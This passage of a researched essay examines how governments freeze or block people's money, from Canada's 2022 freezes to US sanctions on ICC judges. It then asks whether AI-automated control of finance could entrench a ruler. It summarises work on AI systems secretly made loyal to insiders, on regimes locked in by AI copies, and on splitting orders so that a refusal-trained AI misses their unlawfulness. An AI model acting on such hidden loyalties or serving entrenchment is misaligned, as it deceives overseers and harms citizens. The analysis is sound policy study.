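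The freezes lasted about a week at most. By 22 February the police were telling banks they no longer believed the people on the list were taking part, and the government ended the emergency the next day. The protest had lost momentum by then, but police had also arrested 196 people, so it is unclear how much the freezes contributed to its decline. Police had cleared the busiest blocked border crossing, the Ambassador Bridge, before the emergency began.

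The Federal Court ruled in January 2024 that the government had no legal grounds to declare the emergency, and the Federal Court of Appeal agreed in January 2026. The appeal court also found that making banks give customers' financial information to the police and the intelligence service without a warrant violated the constitutional right against unreasonable search and seizure. It did not find that the freezes themselves violated this right, because the right protects privacy rather than property.

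An older law, the Canadian Bill of Rights, does protect property. Two men in the case had lost access to their accounts but had not relied on that law, so the judges did not decide whether the freezes violated it.

A public inquiry concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal test for an emergency, but the lower courts later ruled against the government. The government accuses the courts of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", according to CP24's *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal, according to *Emergencies Act Case* (2026), a statement from CCLA, one of the groups that brought the challenge. The Supreme Court's ruling will come more than four years after the protesters got their money back.

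### Health codes keep depositors out of Zhengzhou

In 2022, four rural banks in China's Henan province, involved in a fraud scandal, stopped letting customers withdraw money online. Customers had to go to the banks' offices in Henan, and some who travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, planned to protest there.

At the time, people in China needed a green code on a phone app to enter most public places. A red code was meant for people who had COVID-19 or had been close to someone who did, and it usually led to quarantine. One customer's code turned red when she arrived in Zhengzhou, although she had tested negative in the previous 48 hours, according to the Global Times. Another customer, Deng, saw his code turn red after he scanned a Zhengzhou station's entry code that someone had shared in a depositors' chat group. The software evidently turned it red because of his identity rather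 than his travel, since he lived in a different province and had not visited Henan in the previous two weeks.

Two city officials ordered this, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. They told three others, including a manager at the city's data company, to make the depositors' codes turn red when scanned in Henan. The order affected 1,317 people, 446 of whom were already in Zhengzhou, Sixth Tone reports. The officials had no legal power to do this. The city's investigators found that they had "decided without authorisation", according to Asia Financial, and all five people involved were punished that June.

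The banks had already frozen the deposits, and the red codes then blocked depositors' one remaining way to ask for their money.

The investigation is good evidence that officials misused the codes, because the city had strong reason to deny it. It is weaker evidence that nobody more senior knew, because the city's own Communist Party disciplinary body carried it out. A national health official said that codes should be used only to control the epidemic (Zhang, *Authorities adamant that health codes must be used for COVID prevention only*, 2022). But two weeks later, more depositors' codes turned red. Many turned green again as soon as the owner phoned the city's hotline (Sixth Tone, *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code*, 2022), so those red codes probably had little to do with infection.

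### China's list of people who don't pay court debts

China's national "social credit" system is mostly a collection of separate records and blacklists kept by courts and government agencies, and much of it concerns businesses. It does not give every citizen a single score that falls when they misbehave, although many people outside China believe it does. Some cities have tried points schemes, and private companies have run their own credit scores.

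The list that most affects individuals is the courts' public blacklist of debtors, which the Supreme People's Court set up in 2013. Suppose a court orders a builder to pay a supplier 200,000 yuan, he doesn't pay, and the supplier asks the court to enforce the judgment. If the court finds that the builder could pay but refuses, or is hiding assets, it can put him on the list. Airlines and railways then refuse to sell him plane tickets or high-speed train seats. He also cannot stay in luxury hotels or pay for his children to attend expensive private schools, and banks become reluctant to lend to him.

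A judge decides who goes on the list, and software then blocks the purchases. Courts must remove people within three working days after they pay. Otherwise a listing usually lasts two years, though courts can extend it for people who obstruct enforcement. A person who thinks the listing is a mistake can ask the court to correct it and, if it refuses, can go to a higher court.

About 8.5 million people were on the list in late 2023. Authorities also reported blocking 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets in 2018, but one person could account for several of those attempts.

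The list openly puts pressure on people, but usually to make them obey a court judgment. Other countries use similar penalties. US states, for example, can suspend the driving licences of parents who don't pay child support. But the list is only as fair as the courts behind it. Liu Hu, an investigative journalist, could not buy plane tickets after he lost a defamation case and the court blacklisted him. His case shows that the list can affect the government's critics, but not that this is its main use.

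### The US lists living immigrants as dead

The US Social Security Administration keeps a file of people who have died and shares it with banks, credit bureaus and other agencies to help prevent payments to dead people and impersonation of them. The file prevents more than $50 million in improper payments a month, according to Senator Hirono's office.

In April 2025 the Social Security Administration (SSA) added 6,231 living immigrants to its death records. SSA OIG (2025), a letter from the agency's inspector general, confirms that the acting commissioner, Leland Dudek, gave the order after the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) supplied the names. The government had allowed the immigrants into the country temporarily and had since withdrawn that permission. The White House wanted to get them to "self-deport" by "removing the monetary incentive" to stay, according to KSL NewsRadio's *What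 we know about the Social Security Administration* (2025). Officials said the first people named were convicted criminals and suspected terrorists, but the inspector general's letter gives only the loss of immigration status as the reason for adding them.

Once someone's Social Security number is listed as a dead person's, other organisations' software can cut off their access to money. An employer cannot legally hire them, and a bank that checks the file may close their account. Few of the people on the list would have lost benefits, since about 1,000 were on Medicaid and 41 received unemployment insurance, according to Latin Times' *6,300 Latino Immigrants Listed as ‘Dead’ by Trump Administration* (2025). For the others, the threat was mainly to their wages and bank accounts, though nobody has published a count of how many accounts banks closed.

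Within two weeks, nearly three dozen people had gone to Social Security offices, proved they were alive and got their records corrected, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead*. In early June the agency removed the death entries for the whole group without a court ordering it to. Unions had sued over access to Social Security data by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, but the Supreme Court let that access continue while the case went on.

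The reversal was partial. On 23 June the agency added a new marker to the same people's records, showing that they had a valid number but no current immigration status. The system that banks use to check Social Security numbers now lists them as "unverified", the New York Times reported. The inspector general decided not to investigate further.

A former SSA executive, Jeremiah Schofield, alleges that DHS sent a second list, with 2.7 million names, in late April 2025. He says a DOGE official told colleagues that the aim was to make people leave or go to a Social Security office for help, where immigration officers could detain them. SSA says it never added those names, according to the Daily Herald, and Schofield says it had not done so by the time he left in October 2025. If his account of the aim is right, officials planned to use the normal way of correcting a mistake to detain people.

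The agency also lists living people as dead by accident. It recorded about 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and later found that 12,504 of the entries, about one in 450, were wrong, according to SSA OIG's *Audit Finds Social Security Administration's Employees Did Not Always Document Reasons* (2026). That total may include some or all of the 6,231 immigrants, but because accidental errors occur, a false death record alone does not prove that anyone intended harm. In the immigrants' case, Dudek's order and the White House's explanation prove the intent.

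### American sanctions reach judges in Europe

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes when national courts do not. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on people who help the court investigate Americans or US allies. The US and Israel are not members, and the US government says the court has no authority over their citizens.

On 20 August 2025 the US sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who had authorised an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions ban him from the US, freeze any assets he has there and forbid Americans and US companies to do business with him. *How U.S. sanctions are luring Europe into a digital trap*, published by IO+, reports that the US has now sanctioned at least 12 of the court's judges, along with its former prosecutor, two deputy prosecutors and a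 staff member.

Guillou lives and works in Europe, but most payment cards there run on the networks of two American companies, Visa and Mastercard. JusticeInfo's *ICC judge urges EU to block US sanctions* reports that his French bank cancelled his Visa card. Amazon and Airbnb also cut him off. Courthouse News' *Sanctioned for justice* reports that banks outside the US closed some sanctioned officials' accounts. When Karim Khan, the court's former prosecutor, sent money to his ex-wife for their children, her account was frozen too. A friend of the judge Beti Hohler lost his Amazon accounts after sending her a Christmas present through Amazon.

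US law forces American companies to stop serving a judge, but it generally doesn't force a European bank to close the judge's account. The bank may close it anyway because it fears for its US business (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The account earns the bank far less than the bank could lose by keeping it, as is also the case with small customers who might be money launderers.

The EU's Blocking Statute forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions. It applies only to sanctions on an official list, and the European Commission had not added the ICC sanctions by early November 2026. Adding them might not be enough, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company can still end a contract with a sanctioned customer without giving a reason. If there is evidence that the company did so to obey US sanctions, however, it has to prove otherwise. Adding the sanctions would therefore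 make it riskier for a bank to drop a judge as a customer, but it could not make Visa provide a card.

On 9 October 2026 the US sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. A temporary licence still allows some dealings with the court, and Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the European Commission to use the Blocking Statute before the licence expires. On 2 December, Amnesty International USA warned in *EU* (2026) that the court could soon lose basic banking services, and called for it to have access to the European Central Bank. The sanctions are still in place, though three of the judges are suing the US government to overturn them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

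### Do banks close accounts over politics?

In the government cases, an order or an official explanation shows why people lost access. Banks rarely publish their reasons, so claims of political debanking usually rest on a leaked document or a pattern of account closures.

In 2023 Coutts, a private bank owned by NatWest, decided to close the accounts of Nigel Farage, the British politician who campaigned for Brexit. He made a data access request and received the minutes of a committee meeting, in which staff had written that his public views did not fit with the bank's position as an "inclusive organisation". NatWest's chief executive, Alison Rose, resigned after admitting that she had discussed his account with a BBC journalist.

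NatWest hired the law firm Travers Smith to investigate. The firm concluded that the closure was lawful and mainly commercial, because Coutts was losing money on Farage, but that the bank had also considered how his views might affect its reputation. Farage called the report a whitewash, and NatWest did pay for it, but the commercial and reputational explanations are compatible. The minutes prove that his views played a part, but not that Coutts would have kept an equally unprofitable customer with milder opinions.

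The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, then asked 34 banks and payment companies why they had closed accounts between July 2022 and June 2023. None reported closing an account mainly because of a customer's political views. This suggests that such closures are rare, but the companies were reporting on themselves, so the results would miss any political closure that a bank had recorded as a commercial one. The regulator said it needed to do more to check the companies' answers.

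In August 2025, US President Trump signed an order, "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans", that required regulators to find out whether banks had turned people away because of their politics, religion or lawful business. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examined the nine largest national banks and reported in December that all nine had made "inappropriate distinctions" between lawful businesses from 2020 to 2023, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC Issues Preliminary Findings on Its Supervisory Review* (2025).

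Large US banks refused to serve some industries or put them through extra review. These included coal, Arctic oil, firearms, private prisons, payday lending, tobacco, pornography, cryptocurrency and "political entities", according to Bankless' *OCC Calls Out America's Largest Banks for Politicized and Unlawful Debanking Behaviors*. Several banks said these industries could damage their reputation, according to American Banker's *OCC says banks limited ties to controversial sectors*.

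These policies are good evidence that banks deliberately treated some lawful industries differently, but much weaker evidence of bias against conservatives. Although progressive campaigners had pressed banks to drop coal and gun companies, tobacco and pornography have critics on both the left and the right. A bank's policy on lending to gun makers is also weak evidence that it would close a gun owner's personal account.

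The Native American Financial Services Association's *OCC Flags Debanking Practices at Nine Large Banks* (2025) reports that the OCC gave no examples of individual customers. GRC Report's *OCC Publishes Early Assessment of Debanking Conduct at Top Banks* adds that the agency was still reviewing thousands of complaints about political or religious debanking. The OCC was carrying out an order from a president who had already said that banks discriminated against conservatives, and against him personally. Its findings about written policies are easy to check against the policies, but its judgement of the banks' motives deserves more caution.

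### Muslim charities and the difference between motive and effect

There is more evidence that account closures affect Muslim charities disproportionately than that banks close the accounts out of hostility to Muslims. In 2014 HSBC closed the account of Finsbury Park Mosque in London, saying only that the mosque fell outside its "risk appetite". The mosque later discovered that World-Check, a database that banks use to screen customers, listed it under terrorism. An extremist preacher had once controlled the mosque, but new trustees had taken over in 2005. In 2017 the database's owner, Thomson Reuters, apologised and paid the mosque £10,000. If HSBC relied on the database, its staff could have closed the account without any hostility to Muslims.

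In a survey by the Institute for Social Policy and Understanding, a US research group, about a quarter of American Muslims reported difficulties with banks, roughly twice the share of the general public. The survey measures people's experiences, so it can't show why the banks acted.

A bank can treat Muslim charities worse without considering religion. Suppose it closes the accounts of 1% of charities that send money to Syria and 0.1% of charities that don't. If half of Muslim charities and 5% of non-Muslim charities send money there, the bank will close the accounts of 0.55% of Muslim charities and about 0.15% of non-Muslim ones, making Muslim charities nearly four times as likely to lose their accounts.

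Comparing Muslim charities with other charities that send money to the same places would help separate the effect of destination from that of religious bias. Destination would explain the gap in how banks treat them if the gap disappeared in this comparison, but the bank would have to explain any gap that remained. A 2017 survey found that about two-thirds of US charities working abroad had trouble with banks, which suggests that destination matters a lot but doesn't rule out religious bias. Even a neutral rule can be unfair if the bank could manage the risk in a less damaging way, such as asking for records of how a charity spends its money.

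### Old lists with a new purpose

In every government case except China's debtor blacklist, the government used records or screening tools that already existed for another purpose. China's courts built the blacklist to put pressure on people.

| Case | What already existed | New use | What the software did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | Police files and banks' customer records | Making protesters leave | Let banks find and block the accounts of named people |
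| Henan | A COVID-19 app | Keeping depositors away | Turned chosen people's codes red when they scanned in |
| Social Security | Death records shared with banks | Making immigrants leave | Spread a false record to other organisations |
| ICC | Sanctions lists and the banks' checks against them | Punishing court officials | Matched names and blocked payments |

Nothing in the court rulings or official accounts suggests that AI chose the targets in any of these cases. People made the lists, and ordinary software matched names or numbers. People also wrote the US banks' industry policies. It is harder to tell for the closed charity accounts, because some banks use trained models to monitor transactions.

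Very few people had to agree because the tools already existed. Five officials were enough in Henan. At the Social Security Administration (SSA), one acting commissioner could order 6,231 false death records because banks already trusted the agency's death file. A senior SSA executive objected and lost his job, the Washington Post reported.

More accurate software would have helped many of the parents and claimants in earlier sections, but it would not have protected these people. The Henan system was meant to stop the depositors whose health codes it turned red, so fixing its errors would only have made it better at stopping them.

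## Could automated control of money entrench power?

A government that cuts its opponents off from their money doesn't necessarily stay in power. Canada's freezes ended within about a week, and Zhengzhou punished the officials who had turned depositors' health codes red. For automated control of money to entrench a ruler, five claims would have to hold:

1. Most money moves through a few institutions that obey official orders, and people have less cash to fall back on.
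2. AI makes it cheap to watch every account and act against individuals, so fewer officials have to agree.
3. People who lose their money can no longer effectively oppose the ruler or correct the system.
4. Courts, elections and staff who refuse orders then fail to stop it.
5. AI keeps the resulting order stable for a long time.

The main works on lock-in are about armies, police forces and bureaucracies, so applying them to bank accounts takes some extrapolation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not automatically support the others. If each of the five claims had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 17%.

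### Cash and other ways around a bank

In rich countries, banks can block most large payments. Cash made up 9% of UK payments in 2024, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade body. European Central Bank surveys found that cash fell from 72% of in-person purchases in the euro area in 2019 to 52% in 2024.

Nobody can freeze banknotes from a distance, and *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes cash as the exception to the tracking of people's spending. But cash is only a partial substitute for a bank account. If a bank freezes a union organiser's account, her friends can give her banknotes for food, but her employer pays wages by transfer, her landlord expects a direct debit, and the union can't easily pay its staff in cash.

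A government can also restrict cash, but it can't target individuals that way. In November 2016 India gave only a few hours' notice before cancelling notes that made up 86% of its currency by value. Nigeria caused a severe cash shortage in early 2023 by replacing its old notes, until the Supreme Court ordered that they stay valid for the rest of the year. Both measures hurt the government's supporters as well as its critics. People can also return to cash quickly, as Thai market vendors did when they feared account freezes.

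A foreign bank doesn't have to obey a domestic order, but it helps only people who can open an account there and move money into it. It may also refuse a customer whom a powerful government has punished, as European banks did with judges of the International Criminal Court. Bitcoin has no issuer who can freeze it. The Feminist Coalition, which supported Nigeria's 2020 protests against police violence, collected donations in bitcoin after losing access to ordinary payment services. To pay rent, someone who holds bitcoin still has to find a landlord who accepts it or a person willing to exchange it for ordinary money.

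Whoever controls people's accounts therefore has almost complete control over whether they can receive wages, pay rent or run an organisation, but much less control over whether they can buy food and make other small purchases.

### Programmable money and stablecoins

Some of the tools that people fear already exist in law, while others are only proposals or speculation.

| Tool | What its operator can do | Status |
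| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary bank account | Block payments | Law and daily practice |
| Stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold the value of a currency | Freeze the tokens at a chosen address | In use, and a coming legal duty for US issuers |
| Central bank money with spending rules | Limit where or when people spend it | Trials in China; the European Commission proposed a ban |
| UK eligibility verification notice | Make a bank report accounts that suggest a benefit claimant is ineligible | Law, in a testing phase |
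| UK direct deduction order | Take a benefit debt from a bank account | Law |
| AI that finds opponents and freezes their accounts without staff | Cut off many people on one order | Speculation |

Programmable money has a rule built into it, such as an expiry date or a list of permitted shops. A standing order, by contrast, automates a payment but leaves the recipient free to spend the money. In October 2020 the Chinese city of Shenzhen gave 50,000 people 200 yuan each in the central bank's digital currency, which they had about a week to spend at participating shops. The time limit applied only to this money, as it would with a voucher, and not to people's savings.

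The European Commission's 2023 proposal for a digital euro would forbid programmable money but allow automatic payments that both sides agree to. In January 2024 the British government and the Bank of England promised that neither would program a digital pound, and that Parliament would have to pass a law before any launch. In the US, a January 2025 executive order stopped federal agencies from issuing a central bank digital currency, though a later president could revoke it.

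Governments can restrict spending without new forms of money, though programmable money could make such restrictions cheaper to extend to everyone. Australia put 80% of some people's benefits on a bank card that blocked alcohol, gambling and cash withdrawals. A new government abolished the card after the 2022 election, but kept other restrictions on benefit spending in some areas.

Stablecoins give the private company that issues them direct control over transfers. When someone sends a token, a shared program checks the sender's address against a list that the issuer maintains, and the transfer fails if the address is on the list. The issuer can block a holder's transfers this way anywhere in the world without involving the holder's bank.

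The US GENIUS Act of July 2025, which takes effect by January 2027, requires issuers it licenses to be able to freeze or destroy tokens when they receive a lawful order. The order must identify the tokens or accounts in reasonable detail and be open to review or appeal, although a holder in another country might have to bring that challenge in the US.

### The UK's powers over benefit claimants' accounts

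The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 became law on 2 December 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Banks and EMIs face detailed new information and account direct deduction obligations*. The Act gives the DWP separate powers to get information from banks and to take money from accounts.

DWP's *Government response to the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act* describes the information power, which lets the department send a bank an eligibility verification notice. The bank must then search the data it holds on specified accounts. For example, the department could ask for accounts that receive Universal Credit and hold more than £16,000. The woman looking after her mother's £17,000 would appear in the results. The department could then question her claim, but the bank would not stop her benefit or freeze her account. The department does not get her full bank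 statements, according to IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* (2026).

This power came into force in early February 2026, together with a section on independent review, under the *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations* (2025). The department first had to consult on a code of practice and publish it, according to the Child Poverty Action Group. By the end of October, the department had issued its first notice (Rhodes, 2026, *Department for Work and Pensions issues first Eligibility Verification Notice*).

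In an answer published by UK Parliament in November, a minister said the department was still testing and refining the process. The checks can cover Universal Credit, Pension Credit and Employment and Support Allowance. Adding another benefit requires Parliament to approve regulations, and the Act excludes the State Pension. Parliament rarely rejects such regulations, so a government with a majority could probably add benefits fairly easily. But the notices would have to serve the Act's purpose of finding incorrect benefit payments, so they don't authorise a search for government critics.

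The code of practice is a weaker limit. Breaking it does not by itself make anyone liable in a civil or criminal court, although a court can consider it as evidence, according to DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026).

A direct deduction order makes a bank take a debt from someone's account. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can also seek to ban debtors from driving. *DWP to ban people from driving to recover benefit debts* (McRae, 2026) reports that experts fear these measures will affect vulnerable people. The department has promised to test the orders before using them widely, according to Hogan Lovells' *Banks’ and EMIs’ new information and account direct deduction obligations*.

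Neither power lets ministers freeze a protester's money. The more realistic concern is that the government and banks are building a system in which the government sends criteria and banks send back the names of customers who match. If a future Parliament allowed criteria based on political donations, banks would already have much of the software needed to apply them. That would take a new law, which nobody in government has proposed.

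The press reported on 9 November that the chancellor, John Healey, had abandoned a plan to let officials see the savings of people applying for Universal Credit (Lynch, 2026, *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped*). It is unclear whether the decision affects the 2025 powers. If the report is right, ministers can still decide against expanding such checks.

### How many people could still refuse?

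Rulers need other people to carry out their orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this keeps states tied to human interests, because officials use their own judgement and soldiers can refuse. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) gives the example of South Korea in December 2024, when the president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but the soldiers did not fire on the unarmed people blocking their way. Tokson argues that an automated force would not hesitate, and that replacing staff with automated systems also removes potential whistleblowers.

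If an order needs *n* officials and each independently has a chance *q* of refusing or leaking it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 1%, that chance is 99% for 500 officials but only 5% for five. Real officials influence each other, and one refusal may not stop an order, but a ruler who needs fewer people still faces less risk.

AI also makes it cheaper to watch accounts. Suppose an analyst paid $50 an hour takes half an hour to review one person's payments for a year. Reviewing 50 million adults would cost $1.25 billion. If a language model could do it for two cents a person, it would cost $1 million. These prices are invented, but they show how a government that had watched only suspects could afford to watch everyone.

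However, small groups can already cut people off without AI. Five officials were enough to misuse the health codes in Henan. AI would help more with other tasks, such as finding less prominent opponents, identifying the friends who help them, and answering thousands of complaints without relying on staff who might sympathize.

It would also make mistakes. Suppose 50,000 of the 50 million adults are organisers, and a model finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 45,000 organisers and 499,500 other people, or about eleven bystanders for every organiser. Some of those bystanders would be soldiers, officials and their relatives, whose support the ruler needs. A government could avoid this by targeting only well-known leaders, but it doesn't need mass surveillance for that. But a ruler might accept the errors if they made everyone else more cautious.

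*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes another danger, which is that a few insiders could make an AI system loyal to them without its other operators knowing. An official who asked such a system to review frozen accounts might get accurate answers about ordinary customers but false ones about the insiders' opponents. This scenario is theoretical and has not happened at a bank or benefits agency.

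### Does losing money stop people from resisting?

Someone without money has trouble paying a lawyer, travelling to a protest or staying on strike. There is more evidence about surveillance than about frozen accounts. Tokson cites early research that found that fewer people protest after public security agencies acquire AI surveillance, but that research doesn't show how much cutting off people's money would add to this effect.

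Opponents can also support each other. If a government freezes the accounts of 1,000 activists who each need $1,000 a month, 100,000 sympathisers could replace that income by giving $10 a month each. The government could then threaten to freeze the donors' accounts too. American sanctions on International Criminal Court officials have already led companies to cut off a friend and a relative of those sanctioned. If most sympathisers stop giving, the government can weaken a whole movement by cutting off a few people.

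In February 2024, shortly before India's election, the tax authorities froze accounts belonging to Congress, the main opposition party, in a dispute over an old tax return, and then took part of the money. Congress said it could not pay for advertising or travel, while the government denied a political motive. The freeze may have lost the party votes, but it still increased its seats from 52 to 99, and the governing party lost its majority.

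Economic pressure on whole countries also has a mixed record. A study by Hufbauer and colleagues counted about a third of sanctions as at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 115 cases from an earlier edition of that study and accepted only five as successes. These figures are a poor guide to what would happen to activists, because a government has far more ways to evade pressure than a person with one bank account. They do show that economic pressure can cause hardship without making people comply.

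Mass cutoffs would hurt the ruler too, because people without bank accounts find it hard to work and pay taxes. If AI did most of the work and its profits funded the government, excluding a tenth of the population might do the ruler little harm. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Few governments are close to relying on AI in this way today.

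### Courts and elections

Courts reversed the cutoffs in several of the earlier cases, such as those in India and Idaho. These cases are good evidence that automated decisions can be reversed. But most of them come from countries where officials still obey judges, so they are weaker evidence of what would happen under a ruler who ignores court orders.

Control of money is most likely to entrench a ruler who has only partial control of the courts and police, because it could weaken the courts or the opposition before they can respond. Freezing opponents' accounts adds little for a ruler who already controls both institutions and can imprison those opponents. A ruler who controls neither may lose in court, as the Canadian government did.

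Speed helps the ruler in such cases, because a bank can freeze an account in minutes, while the first Canadian court ruling took almost two years. If a party loses its campaign funds three weeks before an election, a later judgment can return the money but can't restore any votes the party lost as a result. An emergency hearing before the election would protect the party better than full compensation afterwards.

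### Could AI keep a ruler in power?

Regimes usually change because leaders die, successors want different things and supporters change their minds. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI with at least human abilities could remove these causes of change, allowing a regime to pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. The regime could store its founders' aims digitally, make error-checked copies and use AI systems to apply those aims to new situations. It could also compare later copies with the original and replace any that had drifted.

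*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) similarly argues that a regime with an automated police force and bureaucracy could survive with far fewer human allies. Today even dictators need supporters who could abandon them, but a regime could save a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

These arguments are about what very advanced AI could make possible. They assume that someone can build AI systems that reliably stay loyal and can hold off rivals. Controlling bank accounts does not by itself give a regime either of these abilities.

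Even a very powerful regime may not last. If something has a chance *r* of ending it each year, its chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *r*)^*T*:

| Yearly chance of ending | Survives 10 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Suppose freezing opponents' accounts lowers a regime's yearly risk of losing power from 5% to 4%. Its chance of surviving ten years then rises from 60% to 66%. That increase matters to the people living under the regime, but it is far from making the regime permanent. Control of money gives little protection against a lost war, a split among generals or a struggle over succession. Permanent lock-in would need AI that protects the regime from nearly all of these threats at once.

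Some people who take lock-in seriously admit the case is incomplete. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky calls his own main discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy". One difficulty is that a model that never changes may handle new threats badly, but each update could alter its loyalty. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect advanced AI to manage this by checking its own successors, but nobody can yet test this over long periods.

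Foreign governments could also intervene. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime", but also expect rival states to sabotage any country that seeks dominance through AI. Such sabotage would protect other countries more than the regime's own citizens, because rivals have often tolerated repression that did not threaten them.

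### Dependence that nobody chose

People could also lose control of their society without any ruler trying to hold on to power. Kulveit and colleagues describe companies and governments replacing people with AI because it is cheaper or because their competitors do it. Each decision can make sense on its own. But as the state relies less on people's work and cooperation, it has less reason to listen to them, and officials lose the knowledge they would need to take the work back from AI.

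Suppose a court orders a benefits agency to stop using an AI system that handles seven million claims. If a ruler has become entrenched, the agency could comply but refuses. If the agency has come to depend on the system without anyone choosing that, it is willing to comply but can't, because only 20 employees still know how to calculate a payment. Robodebt fits neither case, because ministers could have ended it at any time.

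*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that people must be able to change those goals later. By this definition, an agency that can no longer change its software's rule for suspending payments has lost control of that decision, even if the software is quite simple and works exactly as designed.

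A service can improve while people lose the ability to challenge it. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compared the histories of email spam filters, ad blockers and two other technologies. Spam filters got much better at keeping inboxes clean, but people's organised ability to contest how they worked collapsed. Google restricted what ad blockers and other extensions could do in its Chrome browser without banning any of them. Users could still switch to Firefox, which kept the older extension interface.

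Something similar could happen in a benefits office. If new software has no option for paying someone while a check is under way, staff can't do it, even though nobody prohibited it. A claimant can't switch to another benefits agency the way an unhappy user can switch browsers. But she may have better legal rights than the browser user, and Gamba and colleagues found that users kept more control where they had formal ways to challenge decisions.

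Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but neglect feedback that would slow it, such as public opposition and conflict. HMRC's retreat over Child Benefit is a small example of such resistance. Kulveit and colleagues reply that economic power can shape politics and culture, which would make it harder for people to organise. Both sides could be right at different stages, since opposition is easiest while agencies still have staff who can run an alternative. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that delegation is not permanent disempowerment if people keep decision rights and realistic replacements.

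### Safeguards that keep decisions reversible

An expiry date ends a freeze unless someone renews the freeze. Canada's emergency would have lapsed after 30 days without an extension, and a British court can freeze an account under the Proceeds of Crime Act for at most two years. But renewal can become routine, as it has in the US, where presidents have renewed a national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. A stronger rule would require new evidence about each person and make the bank's software release the money if no renewal arrives. Some criminals would then get their money back because a court was late.

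The body that reviews a freeze should be separate from the one that ordered it and should be able to instruct the bank directly. A reviewer who could only send cases back, like Idaho's hearing officers, would depend on the goodwill of the officials who froze the account. Separation helps less if one minister appoints both bodies or controls the reviewer's funding.

A protected subsistence amount would let everyone keep enough for food and rent. Germany has a special account that shields more than €1,500 a month from creditors, and UN sanctions against al-Qaeda have allowed exceptions for basic expenses since 2002. Extending such protection to all freezes would let some suspects keep a little stolen money. The protected amount would also be too small to fund a newspaper or an opposition campaign.

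In October 2024 Norway strengthened people's right to pay with cash in shops. Such a right works only if people can get cash. Someone whose account is frozen can't use a cash machine, so they need to receive wages, benefits or gifts in banknotes. Cash also helps tax evaders and money launderers, so many countries limit large cash payments.

Manual fallback means keeping enough trained people to make payments without the software. Suppose an AI system wrongly suspends 100,000 people, and each employee can restore 20 payments a day. With 500 trained employees, the agency would finish in 10 working days. With 20, it would take 250 working days, or about a year. Extra staff are expensive to keep while the software is working, so an agency could train employees from other departments and have them practise regularly.

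Finally, developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend. This could restore some of the resistance lost when automation replaces human staff. But an official could divide the task into harmless-looking pieces. One AI agent might find everyone who donated to a campaign, and another might receive only a list of account numbers to freeze. To judge whether the freeze was lawful, the second agent would need to see the legal order and the reason for it. Officials could also switch to a model without such training. Even a trained AI could misread the law and block a legitimate order, though developers could reduce that risk by having it stop and refer doubtful orders to a court.

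Most of these safeguards work only if the government still obeys the law. Cash, foreign accounts and people's refusal to carry out orders are more useful against a ruler who doesn't, because they can work without the ruler's consent. A manual fallback mainly protects against becoming dependent on the automated system without anyone having chosen it.

### Signs that reversal is becoming harder

An agency's accuracy figures can improve while its decisions become harder to undo, so outsiders need to watch other measures as well.

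| What to measure | Worrying change |
| --- | --- |
| Days between a court's order and the return of someone's money | The delay grows, or officials ignore the order |
| Emergency powers that end on time | Renewal becomes automatic |
| Purposes for which banks must search accounts | Governments add purposes unrelated to the original law |
| Reviewers who can release money directly | Their number or independence falls |
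| Donors, lawyers and relatives cut off for helping someone | The number rises |
| Shops and employers that still handle cash | People can no longer live on cash for a month |
| Staff who can pay people without the AI system | Too few remain to clear a backlog in time |

The first five signs would mainly help detect a ruler entrenching their power, and the last would help detect dependence that nobody chose. The decline of cash could contribute to either. None of these signs proves lock-in, because a slow court or a staff shortage may be temporary.

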